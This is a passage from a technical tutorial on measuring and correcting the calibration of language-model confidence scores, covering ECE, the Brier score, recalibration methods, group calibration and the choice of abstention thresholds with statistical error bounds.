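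Training a second probe on shuffled labels can show how much of the original probe's AUROC comes from a known grouping. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method to study reasoning steps, where success depends partly on a step's position. It shuffles the labels among states at the same position, trains a second probe on the shuffled labels, and subtracts that probe's AUROC from the original's. A developer could do the same with topics. If the original probe scores 0.80 and one trained on labels shuffled within each topic scores 0.72, only 0.08 of the AUROC reflects more than the topic's average accuracy.

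Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question controls for topic and difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they could still separate a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same question. So hidden states can carry some information about a particular attempt, though an AUROC over many questions may mostly measure difficulty.

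Paired answers can still differ in style. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that one standard method for finding a "correctness" direction in hidden states mostly detects whether a text looks like an answer. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, taking the incorrect one from the model's own attempts where possible. If the correct answers come from a reference list, a probe may learn to distinguish the model's writing from the reference's. Taking both answers from the model and matching them for length and format is safer.

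These controls also apply to trained judges. A simple baseline is a judge that sees only the question. If its AUROC is close to that of a judge that also sees the answer, the answer contributes little to the score.

### Labelled data and refitting

The table shows how much data researchers used, which may be more than the minimum needed.

| Scorer | Graded data in experiments | Access needed | When to retrain |
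|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | Answers to maths or HotpotQA questions, from training sets of 15,000 and 20,000 | Text of the answer | When the subjects or the model's typical mistakes change |
| Probe | 2,000 answers (Cheang and colleagues) to about 10,000 (Zhang and colleagues) | Hidden states | After any change to the model's weights |
| RLCR | 15,000 or 20,000 questions, with 32 attempts at each | Ability to train the model | For each new base model |

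Training with RLCR on 20,000 questions requires 640,000 grades, so it is practical only where automatic grading is reliable. Damani and colleagues used exact matching for HotpotQA and limited the maths training to problems with numerical answers.

When training a judge or probe, the number of incorrect answers in the data matters as much as the total. If a model gets 95% of the questions right, 2,000 graded answers contain only 100 incorrect ones. Cheang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which makes better use of the scarce incorrect ones but distorts the probabilities. If 90% of live answers are correct, a score of 0.5 from a probe trained on a balanced set corresponds to a probability of about 0.9, so the developer must correct the scores before using them.

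A probe's weights apply to one version of one model, because further training changes the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to answer more accurately and refitted the probe each time. The refitted probes' AUROC stayed fairly stable, while token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much less informative for Llama 3.1 8B. At an average coverage of 56%, selective risk after training was 26.0% with the refitted probe and 27.4% with semantic entropy. Because of the refitting, these results don't show how badly a probe fitted before the training would have done.

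The developer should also refit a probe after changing the prompt format or the token whose hidden state the probe reads. A judge that reads only text will keep producing scores after a provider updates the answering model, so a loss of accuracy is easy to miss. Grading a few hundred answers from the new version is enough for a rough check.

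## Measuring calibration and correcting the scores

A developer checks calibration by comparing the scores with the grades. Suppose the developer has 100 graded answers that were not used to build the score, and the score takes only three values.

| Score | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 80% | +0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 70% | +0.05 |
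| 0.45 | 30 | 15 | 50% | −0.05 |
| 0.74 (average) | 100 | 68 | 68% | +0.06 |

This is a reliability table. A reliability diagram plots the same figures, with the score on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated score follows the diagonal. Here the points for 0.95 and 0.75 fall below the diagonal, which means the score is overconfident there, and the point for 0.45 lies above it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so printing the counts beside it is useful.

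### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, ignoring its sign. If group *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, with an average score of *s*ₖ and an accuracy of *a*ₖ, then

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |*a*ₖ − *s*ₖ|.

In the example, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.09. The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, 0.15. Guo and colleagues used ECE as their main measure when they found that the image and text classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that language models were also poorly calibrated when answering questions.

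The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct answer scored 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the total and an incorrect one adds 0.9025. Over all 100 answers the average is 0.2125. With *ā* as the overall accuracy, it splits into three parts:

Brier = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*s*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *ā*)² + *ā*(1 − *ā*).

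The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration and equals 0.0105. Resolution, which the formula subtracts, measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall 68% and equals 0.0156. The last part, uncertainty, is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176 and depends only on how often the model is right. The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same score.

Correcting the confidence scores can therefore remove only a small part of this Brier score. Perfect recalibration would lower it by 0.0105, to 0.2020, while a constant confidence score of 0.68 would give a Brier score of 0.2176.

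Terven and colleagues note that a lower Brier score can come from better resolution instead of better calibration. In their experiment, the correction didn't change which answers shared a score, so the whole improvement came from better calibration.

### Calibration above the threshold

An operator with a threshold of 0.9 shows users only the 40 answers scored 0.95. The scores imply that 5% of these are wrong, but 20% are, four times as many. The ECE of 0.09 understates this gap of 0.15 because 60% of its weight falls on answers the system withholds. The problem gets worse as coverage falls. If only ten of the 100 answers were above the threshold, a gap of 0.15 among them would add just 0.015 to the ECE.

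A developer should therefore compare the average score with the accuracy among answers above the intended threshold, and report an interval. For eight errors in 40 answers, Wilson's method, a standard formula that suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 35% for the error rate. The implied 5% is well outside this interval. If it were the true error rate, fewer than one in a thousand samples of this size would contain eight or more errors.

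Strict targets need more data. Estimating an error rate near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 graded answers above the threshold. At a coverage of 40%, that means grading about 1,150 answers chosen at random. If the threshold is already fixed, the developer needs to grade only the answers above it.

The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate the uncertainty of measures such as ECE, which have no simple formula for it. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the graded answers, with replacement, and recomputes the measure. After repeating this 1,000 times or more, the developer takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. If the set contains several answers to each question, the developer should resample whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

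### How bins and sample size distort the error

Most scores take many values, so the developer has to sort the answers into bins before computing ECE. Wide bins make the error look too small, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside them. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average score is 0.74, the accuracy is 68%, and the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.06.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning can make the calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. When they tested an image classifier after a standard correction, its error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but with finer bins they found it was at least twice that.

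Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. A bin's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance, and ECE counts the difference as error in either direction. Even if the scores in the example were perfectly calibrated, samples of 100 answers with the same group sizes would have an average ECE of about 0.05. The measured 0.09 is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems. The eight errors above the threshold are much stronger evidence.

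*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and can lead a developer to choose the wrong correction. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect on a language model, DeepSeek-8B, using questions about gender stereotypes. The average ECE was 0.263 (standard deviation 0.038) in random subsets of 50 questions and 0.240 (standard deviation 0.008) in subsets of 500. The second standard deviation is artificially small because the full set had only 771 questions, so the subsets overlapped heavily.

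#### Choosing the bins

Bins with equal numbers of answers usually work better than bins of equal width. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that equal widths can leave some bins nearly empty, which makes their accuracies unreliable. Its rule for the number of bins gives 11 for 1,000 answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) tries the cube root of the sample size as one option, which gives ten bins for the same sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a squared version of ECE, that the number of bins has to grow more slowly than the sample for the bias to disappear. With one bin for every ten answers, the estimate would stay biased however many answers the developer graded.

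Stated confidence needs different treatment because it clusters on a few numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 mostly gave values such as 90, 95 and 100 on a multiple-choice test. Switching from 10 to 20 equal-width bins changed its ECE by about 13% in relative terms, with the same answers and scores. Treating each common value as its own group, as in the example, avoids this dependence on the number of bins.

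#### Alternatives to plain ECE

An alternative is to estimate how much of each squared gap is due to chance and subtract it. For a group of *n* answers with accuracy *a*, this means subtracting *a*(1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1). In the example, this lowers the reliability term from 0.0105 to 0.0041, so more than half of the apparent miscalibration could be noise. Kumar and colleagues took the method from weather forecasting and show that it needs fewer graded answers than the plain estimate.

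ECE-sweep chooses the number of bins automatically, using as many equal-count bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* introduced ECE-sweep and found that it worked better than the subtraction method for miscalibrated models but worse for perfectly calibrated ones. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its measurements of language models.

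Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use a fitted curve to set the bins of a reliability diagram. The curve never falls, and each level stretch acts as a bin. The diagram is reproducible because nobody chooses the bins by hand, and the method also splits the Brier score into components. A band around the diagonal can show how far the curve would stray from it by chance if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

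*V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction on some of the answers and measures how much it improves the scores on the rest. On a small sample the correction can fit badly, so this method tends to underestimate the calibration error, while plain ECE tends to overestimate it. With only a few hundred answers, running both gives a rough range for the error.

### What the AUROC adds

A score with a low calibration error may still fail to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, like the constant score of 0.6 described earlier. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, a model that is highly confident in everything can have a deceptively low ECE.

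Pairing each of the 68 correct answers in the example with each of the 32 incorrect ones gives 2,176 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 1,083 pairs, and the scores tie in 670, each of which counts as one half. The AUROC is (1,083 + 335)/2,176, or 0.65. The confidence score ranks answers poorly, which matters more to an operator than its ECE.

The AUROC averages over the whole range of scores, so two scoring methods with the same AUROC can have very different error rates among their top 20% of answers. It therefore complements the error rate above the threshold but can't replace it.

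### Four ways to correct the scores

To correct the scores, a developer uses the calibration set to fit a function that turns each old score into a new one, then applies it unchanged to later answers. Testing the correction requires graded answers outside the calibration set. Some corrections replace each score with the accuracy observed in the calibration set, so their ECE on that set is zero by construction.

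#### Logistic scaling

Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve. Let *z* be the log-odds of the old score *s*, which is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The new score is

*q* = 1/(1 + e^−(*az* + *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the values that make the observed grades most probable. The input *z* can also be a raw number such as semantic entropy, for which *a* should come out negative.

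Fitting the 100 answers gives *a* = 0.44 and *b* = 0.18. The scores 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45 become 0.81, 0.66 and 0.52, compared with accuracies of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so a developer working with stated percentages should first limit them to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

Because the method estimates only two numbers, a few hundred graded answers are usually enough, provided they include several dozen errors. When Terven and colleagues fitted the curve on 8,000 graded answers instead of 500, the Brier score on trivia fell only from 0.189 to 0.188. The method fails when the true relation between score and accuracy has a different shape from the curve. If a score is overconfident between 0.6 and 0.8 but accurate elsewhere, no choice of *a* and *b* will correct that range without making the scores outside it less accurate.

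#### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used on their RLHF models, divides the log-odds by a single number *T*. This is the same as logistic scaling with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/*T*. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the best *T* is typically above 1 because classifiers tend to be overconfident. This *T* is separate from the sampling temperature.

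Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their image and text datasets. It has only one number to estimate, so it can work with even fewer answers than logistic scaling. Its weakness is that it can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. In the example, the best *T* is 1.97, and the three scores become 0.82, 0.64 and 0.47. The middle group goes from five points overconfident to six points underconfident, and the lowest group still scores below 0.5 although half its answers are correct. Logistic scaling is the safer default for free-form answers, where 0.5 has no special meaning.

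#### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the answers by score, groups answers with the same score into a block, and uses each block's accuracy as the new score for its answers. Whenever a block has a higher accuracy than the next block up, it merges the two and assigns their combined accuracy to the merged block, repeating this until no such pair remains.

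The three groups in the example are already in order, so their new scores are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. If 26 of the 30 answers scored 0.75 had been correct, that group's accuracy would be 87%, higher than the 80% of the group scored above it. The procedure would then merge the two groups and give all 70 answers a score of 58/70, or 0.83.

Because the curve can take any rising shape, it follows chance patterns in small samples, especially at its ends. If the five highest-scoring answers in the calibration set all have different scores and are all correct, they and any later answer with a score that high will get 1.00, which would pass every threshold below 1. For a block of 25 answers with an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is eight percentage points. About 1,000 graded answers is a sensible minimum, and more are needed if few of them lie above the threshold.

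#### Histogram binning

Histogram binning sorts the calibration answers into a fixed number of bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. With one bin per score value, it also gives 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50 in the example. A bin with 80% accuracy needs 64 answers to keep the standard error to five points, so ten such bins need 640. Fewer bins need less data but give more answers the same score, so the operator has fewer thresholds to choose from. Chance can also reverse the order of neighbouring bins, since the method doesn't require accuracy to rise with the original score.

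One advantage of histogram binning is that it produces only a few distinct scores, so measuring their calibration on a test set doesn't hide errors inside bins. Kumar and colleagues combined this advantage with that of logistic scaling, which needs little data. Their method fits a curve first, divides its outputs into equal-count bins, and gives each answer the average output of its bin. The outputs in a bin vary much less than the grades, which are all 0 or 1, so the average output is more stable than the average grade. With 100 bins, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning on one set of images and a fifth as large on another.

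| Method | New scores for 0.95, 0.75, 0.45 | Graded answers, roughly | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic scaling | 0.81, 0.66, 0.52 | 200 to 500 | The true relation has another shape |
| Temperature scaling | 0.82, 0.64, 0.47 | 100 to 300 | Scores cannot cross 0.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 | 1,000 or more | Extreme values at the ends |
| Histogram binning | 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 | 50 to 100 per bin | Many ties; noisy bins |

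The sample sizes are rules of thumb based on the sampling errors above. With fewer than about 1,000 graded answers, a developer should start with logistic scaling and switch to another method only if a reliability table on separate answers shows a clear bend that the logistic curve doesn't fit.

After any of these corrections, the system returns no answers at a threshold of 0.9. This is right because none of the three groups is 90% correct. The old scores overstated the system's accuracy, and correcting them reveals this before users see the errors.

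### Why rescaling cannot improve the ranking

The AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher score. A correction that always rises with the old score, such as logistic scaling with a positive *a*, keeps the order of every pair, so it cannot change the AUROC. The risk-coverage curve also stays the same, because the 40 highest-scoring answers are still the same 40. Only the threshold that selects them changes, from somewhere below 0.95 to somewhere below 0.81.

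Isotonic regression and histogram binning can change the AUROC slightly by creating ties. Ties usually remove useful information about the order of the answers, though they can help a little where the original score ranked answers backwards. A substantially better ranking requires information that the original score doesn't contain, such as a second kind of score or the topic of the question.

### Calibration within groups

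Scores that are calibrated over a whole set of questions can still be far off for one kind of question. This example is adapted from *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024). Suppose that 20 of the 40 answers scored 0.95 are about geography, with 19 correct, and 20 are about medicine, with 13 correct. Histogram binning gives all 40 a score of 0.80, which matches their combined accuracy. But the geography answers are right 95% of the time and the medical ones 65%, so a user who asks only medical questions sees scores that are 15 points too high.

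Correcting each topic separately gives scores of 0.95 for geography and 0.65 for medicine. The medical answers that used to rank first now rank below the group with a corrected score of 0.70, and the AUROC for all 100 answers rises from 0.65 to 0.69. A threshold of 0.9 returns the 20 geography answers, one of which is wrong. The gain is real only if the difference between topics also appears in new answers. Twenty answers are too few to tell, since one error in 20 is consistent with an error rate from 1% to 24%.

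#### The method of Manggala and colleagues

The name QA-calibration stands for a stricter requirement. Among answers that have the same score and belong to the same group of questions and answers, the share that is correct must equal the score. Free-form questions don't come with fixed groups, so Manggala and colleagues build them automatically:

1. A small language model, DistilBERT, turns each question and answer into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its content.
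2. A procedure called a kd-tree splits the set in half at the median of one of these numbers, then splits each half at the median of another, and so on to a chosen depth. With no splits, the requirement reduces to ordinary calibration.
3. Histogram binning with equal-count bins runs separately in each group.

Groups with few answers would get unreliable corrections this way. A second version fits a logistic curve to each group but pulls the curves of small groups towards the overall curve. It then bins the values of these curves instead of the grades.

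The groups need not correspond to topics. Of three groups picked at random from a set of science questions, two seemed to be about water and animals, while the questions in the third probably had only their form in common. An operator who needs reliable scores for medicine should define a group of medical questions directly, which the method allows.

#### Results

The experiments used stated confidence from Mistral and Gemma on five question sets, with Llama 3.1 as the grader. The table shows results on trivia when the models stated their confidence as a percentage. Group error is the calibration error averaged over the groups, where lower is better. The other measure is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of answers with confidence above each threshold from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

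| Correction | Mistral: group error | Area | Gemma: group error | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 0.582 | 0.527 | 0.417 |
| Logistic scaling | 0.270 | 0.352 | 0.258 | 0.225 |
| Histogram binning | 0.409 | 0.525 | 0.429 | 0.370 |
| Histogram binning in each group | 0.242 | 0.618 | 0.249 | 0.381 |
| Logistic curve for each group, then binning | 0.191 | 0.573 | 0.192 | 0.417 |

The group corrections reduced the group error. Ordinary histogram binning left it high and slightly worsened it for Mistral. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the group correction that uses logistic curves cut Mistral's group error from 0.639 to 0.149, while ordinary logistic scaling cut it to 0.258. Grouping the answers by a different procedure or with a different language model gave similar results on another question set.

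However, Manggala and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are designed to minimise the error measured in the comparison. Their trivia test set also had only about 1,100 answers, split across groups and bins, so chance probably accounts for part of the remaining error.

The evidence that group corrections help decide which answers to give is weaker. In the table, one version of the corrections improved the area for Mistral, but neither version improved it for Gemma. On science questions with Gemma, the area fell from 0.421 without correction to 0.386 with the logistic version. Manggala and colleagues interpret a higher area as better ranking, but the measure also depends on the scores' numerical values. Logistic scaling with a positive slope doesn't change the ranking, yet it lowered Mistral's area from 0.582 to 0.352. The AUROC, or the error rate at a fixed coverage, would have been a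 fairer test.

#### How many answers each group needs

Manggala and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in each bin. If every bin holds at least *b* of the *N* calibration answers, the corrected scores in all bins and groups are within

ε = √(ln(2*N*/(*b*α)) / (2(*b* − 1)))

of the true accuracy, except with probability α. To keep ε at 0.1, they recommend about 300 answers per bin when *N* is 1,000, and about 500 when *N* is 20,000. A calibration set of 1,000 answers therefore supports about three bins in total, across all groups. With 50 answers per bin, a set of 8,000 and α at 0.1, the guaranteed margin is 0.29, too wide to support a threshold. The actual errors are usually smaller than the guarantee, which has to cover the worst case.

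Few developers will have enough data for narrow groups. They can instead choose five or ten groups that matter, defined by features such as subject, language and question type, and check the error rate above the threshold in each, with its confidence interval. Among 20 perfectly calibrated groups, one on average will fall outside its 95% interval by chance, so developers should confirm a suspicious result on fresh answers before adding a separate correction for that group.

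### When the questions change

A correction reflects how scores related to accuracy in the calibration set. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the calibration and test data come from the same distribution, and the formal error-rate guarantees used to choose thresholds need a similar assumption. If live questions differ from the calibration set, the corrected scores can be wrong again, as Terven and colleagues found when they applied a correction fitted on trivia to real search queries.

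One cause is a change in the mix of questions. In the example with two topics, answers with an original score of 0.95 are 80% correct because half are about geography and half about medicine. If four-fifths of live answers at that score are about medicine, accuracy falls to 71%, even though accuracy within each topic is unchanged. Correcting the scores separately for each topic solves this problem.

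The relation between score and accuracy can also change within a topic or be unknown for a new one. A model may state 95% confidence both on history questions that its training data covered well and on questions about a company's internal policies, where it is guessing. Grading the history answers doesn't measure how often those guesses are right. The scores can be too high or too low, as Damani and colleagues' results on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA showed.

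A developer can estimate this risk before launch by fitting the correction on all topics but one, testing it on the missing topic, and repeating this for each topic. If the error rate above the threshold is close to the implied rate every time, the correction is more likely to carry over to similar new topics. A random split of the questions can't show this, because every topic appears in both the fitting and test sets. Splitting by date, with the newest questions as the test set, gives a similar check for gradual change.

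After launch, operators can compare the distribution of scores and topics with that of the calibration set without grading any answers. A large difference is a reason to grade new answers, but similar distributions don't prove that accuracy is unchanged, and checking that requires grading live answers. If 200 live answers above the threshold have an average corrected score of 0.90, about 20 should be wrong, and more than 28 errors would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

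If the check fails and new grades are scarce, the developer can keep the slope *a* of the logistic curve and refit only *b*. Suppose 65% of live answers with a corrected score of 0.80 are correct. Refitting *b* then lowers the log-odds of every score by 0.77, so 0.66 becomes 0.47. This assumes that the log-odds are off by the same amount at every score, so the developer should refit both *a* and *b* once a few hundred live answers have grades.

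## Choosing the threshold

A developer can set the threshold in two ways. If the developer knows how harmful a wrong answer and an abstention each are, a short formula gives the threshold. If someone has instead set a limit on the error rate, the developer searches a calibration set for the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within that limit. The two methods can give very different thresholds for the same system, because the formula applies to each answer separately, while the error limit applies to the average across answers.

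### Starting from costs

The cost rule goes back to Chow's 1970 paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections. A correct answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses *L*, and an abstention costs *C*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, giving it earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while abstaining earns −*C*. Answering is better when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*C*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L* − *C*, so the system should answer when

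*p* > (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*).

When abstaining is free, *L* is the error penalty and the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Loss for an error, *L* | Threshold if *C* = 0 | Threshold if *C* = 0.5 | Threshold if *C* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | always answer | always answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.98 |

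The top row describes most benchmarks, which give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making, and OpenAI argues that this is why models keep guessing. A developer can also state the penalty for errors in the prompt and leave the model to answer or abstain.

The formula also gives the loss that a threshold implies. If abstaining scores zero, a threshold *t* implies that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) times what a correct answer gains. An operator who picks 0.99 because it sounds safe is therefore treating one wrong answer as being as bad as 99 correct answers are good.

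The cost of abstaining depends on what happens afterward. Suppose a correct automatic reply is worth $5 to a company and a wrong one costs it $45, so *L* is 9. When the system abstains, an employee writes a correct reply, also worth $5, but the working time costs $10. Abstaining therefore loses $5, so *C* is 1 and the threshold is 0.8. If the employee's time cost only $5, abstaining would break even and the threshold would be 0.9. A developer who counted that $5 of working time but forgot the value of the employee's reply would set *C* to 1, lower the threshold to 0.8, and release answers that lose money on average.

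The formula works only with calibrated scores. In the earlier example, answers scored 0.95 were right only 80% of the time. They pass a threshold of 0.9, but with *L* at 9 they earn an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 each.

A developer who doesn't trust the numerical values of the confidence scores can total the points each possible threshold would earn on a set of graded answers and pick the threshold with the highest total. For the ten invented answers in the introductory example, with *L* at 3 and no penalty for abstaining, giving the three highest-scored answers earns 3 points, giving the top four earns 0, and giving all ten loses 6. Choosing a threshold for real use takes far more than ten answers, and the chosen threshold will look better on the answers used to find it than on new ones.

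A rough estimate of the loss from a wrong answer is often good enough. If abstaining carries no loss, a loss between 5 and 15 puts the threshold between 0.83 and 0.94. The loss can also vary by question, so the threshold can be higher for drug doses than for film trivia. But in some applications, nobody can give a sensible figure for the loss. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of deciding when an autopilot should disengage, and lets the user set a limit on the error rate instead.

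### A threshold on each answer and a limit on the average

Suppose a system's calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.9 releases the top 10% of answers. Their average score is 0.95, so 5% of them are wrong. If the operator can accept an error rate of up to 10%, they can lower the threshold to 0.8. The answers above 0.8 have an average score of 0.9, and releasing them doubles coverage to 20%.

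The extra answers score between 0.8 and 0.9, and 15% of them are wrong. They are acceptable under the limit only because the answers above 0.9 bring the average down. With *L* at 9 and free abstention, they lose points:

| Threshold | Answers per 1,000 questions | Correct | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0 |

If an operator considers a wrong answer nine times as bad as a correct one is good, and therefore allows up to 10% errors, the system has no net benefit when its error rate reaches that limit. The same is true for any loss *L* at an average error rate of 1/(1 + *L*).

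The overall error rate can also be low when many bad guesses are released, if most of the questions are easy. If 900 of 1,000 answers are certain to be correct and the other 100 have a score of 0.1, releasing all 1,000 gives an error rate of 9%. This meets a 10% limit, although 90 of the 100 low-scoring answers are wrong.

An error limit is the right choice when a contract or regulator specifies one, or when users judge the system by how often its answers are wrong. The cost rule is better when the harm comes from individual answers. An operator can use both by releasing only answers that score above the cost threshold and checking that their error rate is within the limit.

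### Starting from an error limit

The simplest way to meet a limit of 5% is to take the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the calibration answers are wrong. But some thresholds will look better than they are by chance, and the search favours those. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a score's ability to rank errors doesn't certify the error rate of the released answers. To allow for chance, the developer replaces the observed error rate with an upper confidence bound:

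1. Choose the error limit *r* and a failure probability δ, which is the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold that breaks the limit. A δ of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.
2. Grade a calibration set that played no part in building the score, and sort it by score.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the *n* answers above it and the *k* wrong ones among them.
4. Compute the upper confidence bound *b* on the error rate.
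5. Take the lowest threshold with a bound of *r* or less, after correcting for the number of thresholds tested.

The bound is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors among *n* answers would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σⱼ (*n* choose *j*) *b*ʲ(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*.

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which a spreadsheet can compute as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

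If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ. To certify an error rate of 5% at 95% confidence, *n* must be at least ln 0.05/ln 0.95, which rounds up to 59. For 1% it is 299. Each observed error raises the requirement:

| Errors among the released answers | Answers needed for a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
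| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 167 | 336 | 1,693 |

These counts include only answers above the threshold, so at 40% coverage, getting 299 released answers requires grading about 750 questions. The observed error rate also has to be well below the limit. Certifying a 5% limit takes 336 released answers if ten are wrong, an observed rate of 3%, but about 1,350 if the observed rate is 4%.

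Simpler bounds need much more data. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate. Even with no errors, it requires 600 answers instead of 59 to certify 5%, and about 15,000 instead of 299 to certify 1%. It is easier to compute, but with modern software that is little reason to use it.

If no threshold passes but the observed error rate among the highest-scoring answers is below the limit, grading more answers may be enough. If that rate is above the limit, the system probably needs a better scoring method or a better model, because too many wrong answers receive high scores.

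### Correcting for many thresholds

Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold that breaks the limit. If 20 thresholds break the limit and the tests are independent, the chance of passing at least one could be as high as 64%. Real tests use overlapping sets of answers, since every answer that scores above 0.9 also scores above 0.8, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well over 5%.

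*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes corrections that keep the overall failure probability at or below δ. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With δ = 0.05 and 20 candidates, each test uses 0.0025, and certifying a 5% error rate requires 117 released answers with no errors instead of 59.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. The developer tests them in an order chosen in advance, usually from the strictest down, and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can be selected only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

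The table applies both corrections to an invented calibration set of 2,000 answers, with an error limit of 5%. For five candidates, Bonferroni requires 99% confidence in each test.

| Threshold | Answers above it | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.85 | 700 | 23 | 3.3% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
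| 0.80 | 900 | 37 | 4.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.75 | 1,100 | 54 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 6.6% |

A developer who looked only at the observed error rates would choose a threshold of 0.75, for a coverage of 55%. In fixed-sequence testing, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 pass and 0.80 fails, so the selected threshold is 0.85, with a coverage of 35%. The Bonferroni correction gives a threshold of 0.90 and a coverage of 25%.

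Fixed-sequence testing is valid only if the developer sets the order without looking at the grades and stops at the first failure. Skipping a failed threshold because a lower one passes brings back the original problem. If fewer than 59 answers lie above the first threshold, that threshold can't pass a 5% limit even if every answer is correct, and the search ends without selecting a threshold. To avoid this, the developer can use the scores of some ungraded questions to choose a starting threshold that releases a few hundred answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with δ divided among them.

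Another option is to split the graded answers in half, choose a threshold freely on one half, and test only that threshold on the other. This needs no correction but leaves only half the answers for the test.

### How the published methods perform

#### Image classifiers

Geifman and El-Yaniv find the threshold by binary search, lowering it when the bound is within the limit and raising it when it isn't. With 5,000 calibration answers this takes 13 steps, and each step uses δ/13. The method assumes that the calibration and live examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

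They tested it on image classifiers with δ at 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, a 1% error limit gave 79% coverage and a test error rate of 0.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, even a 2% limit gave only 21% coverage. Test error was below the computed bound in every case they report.

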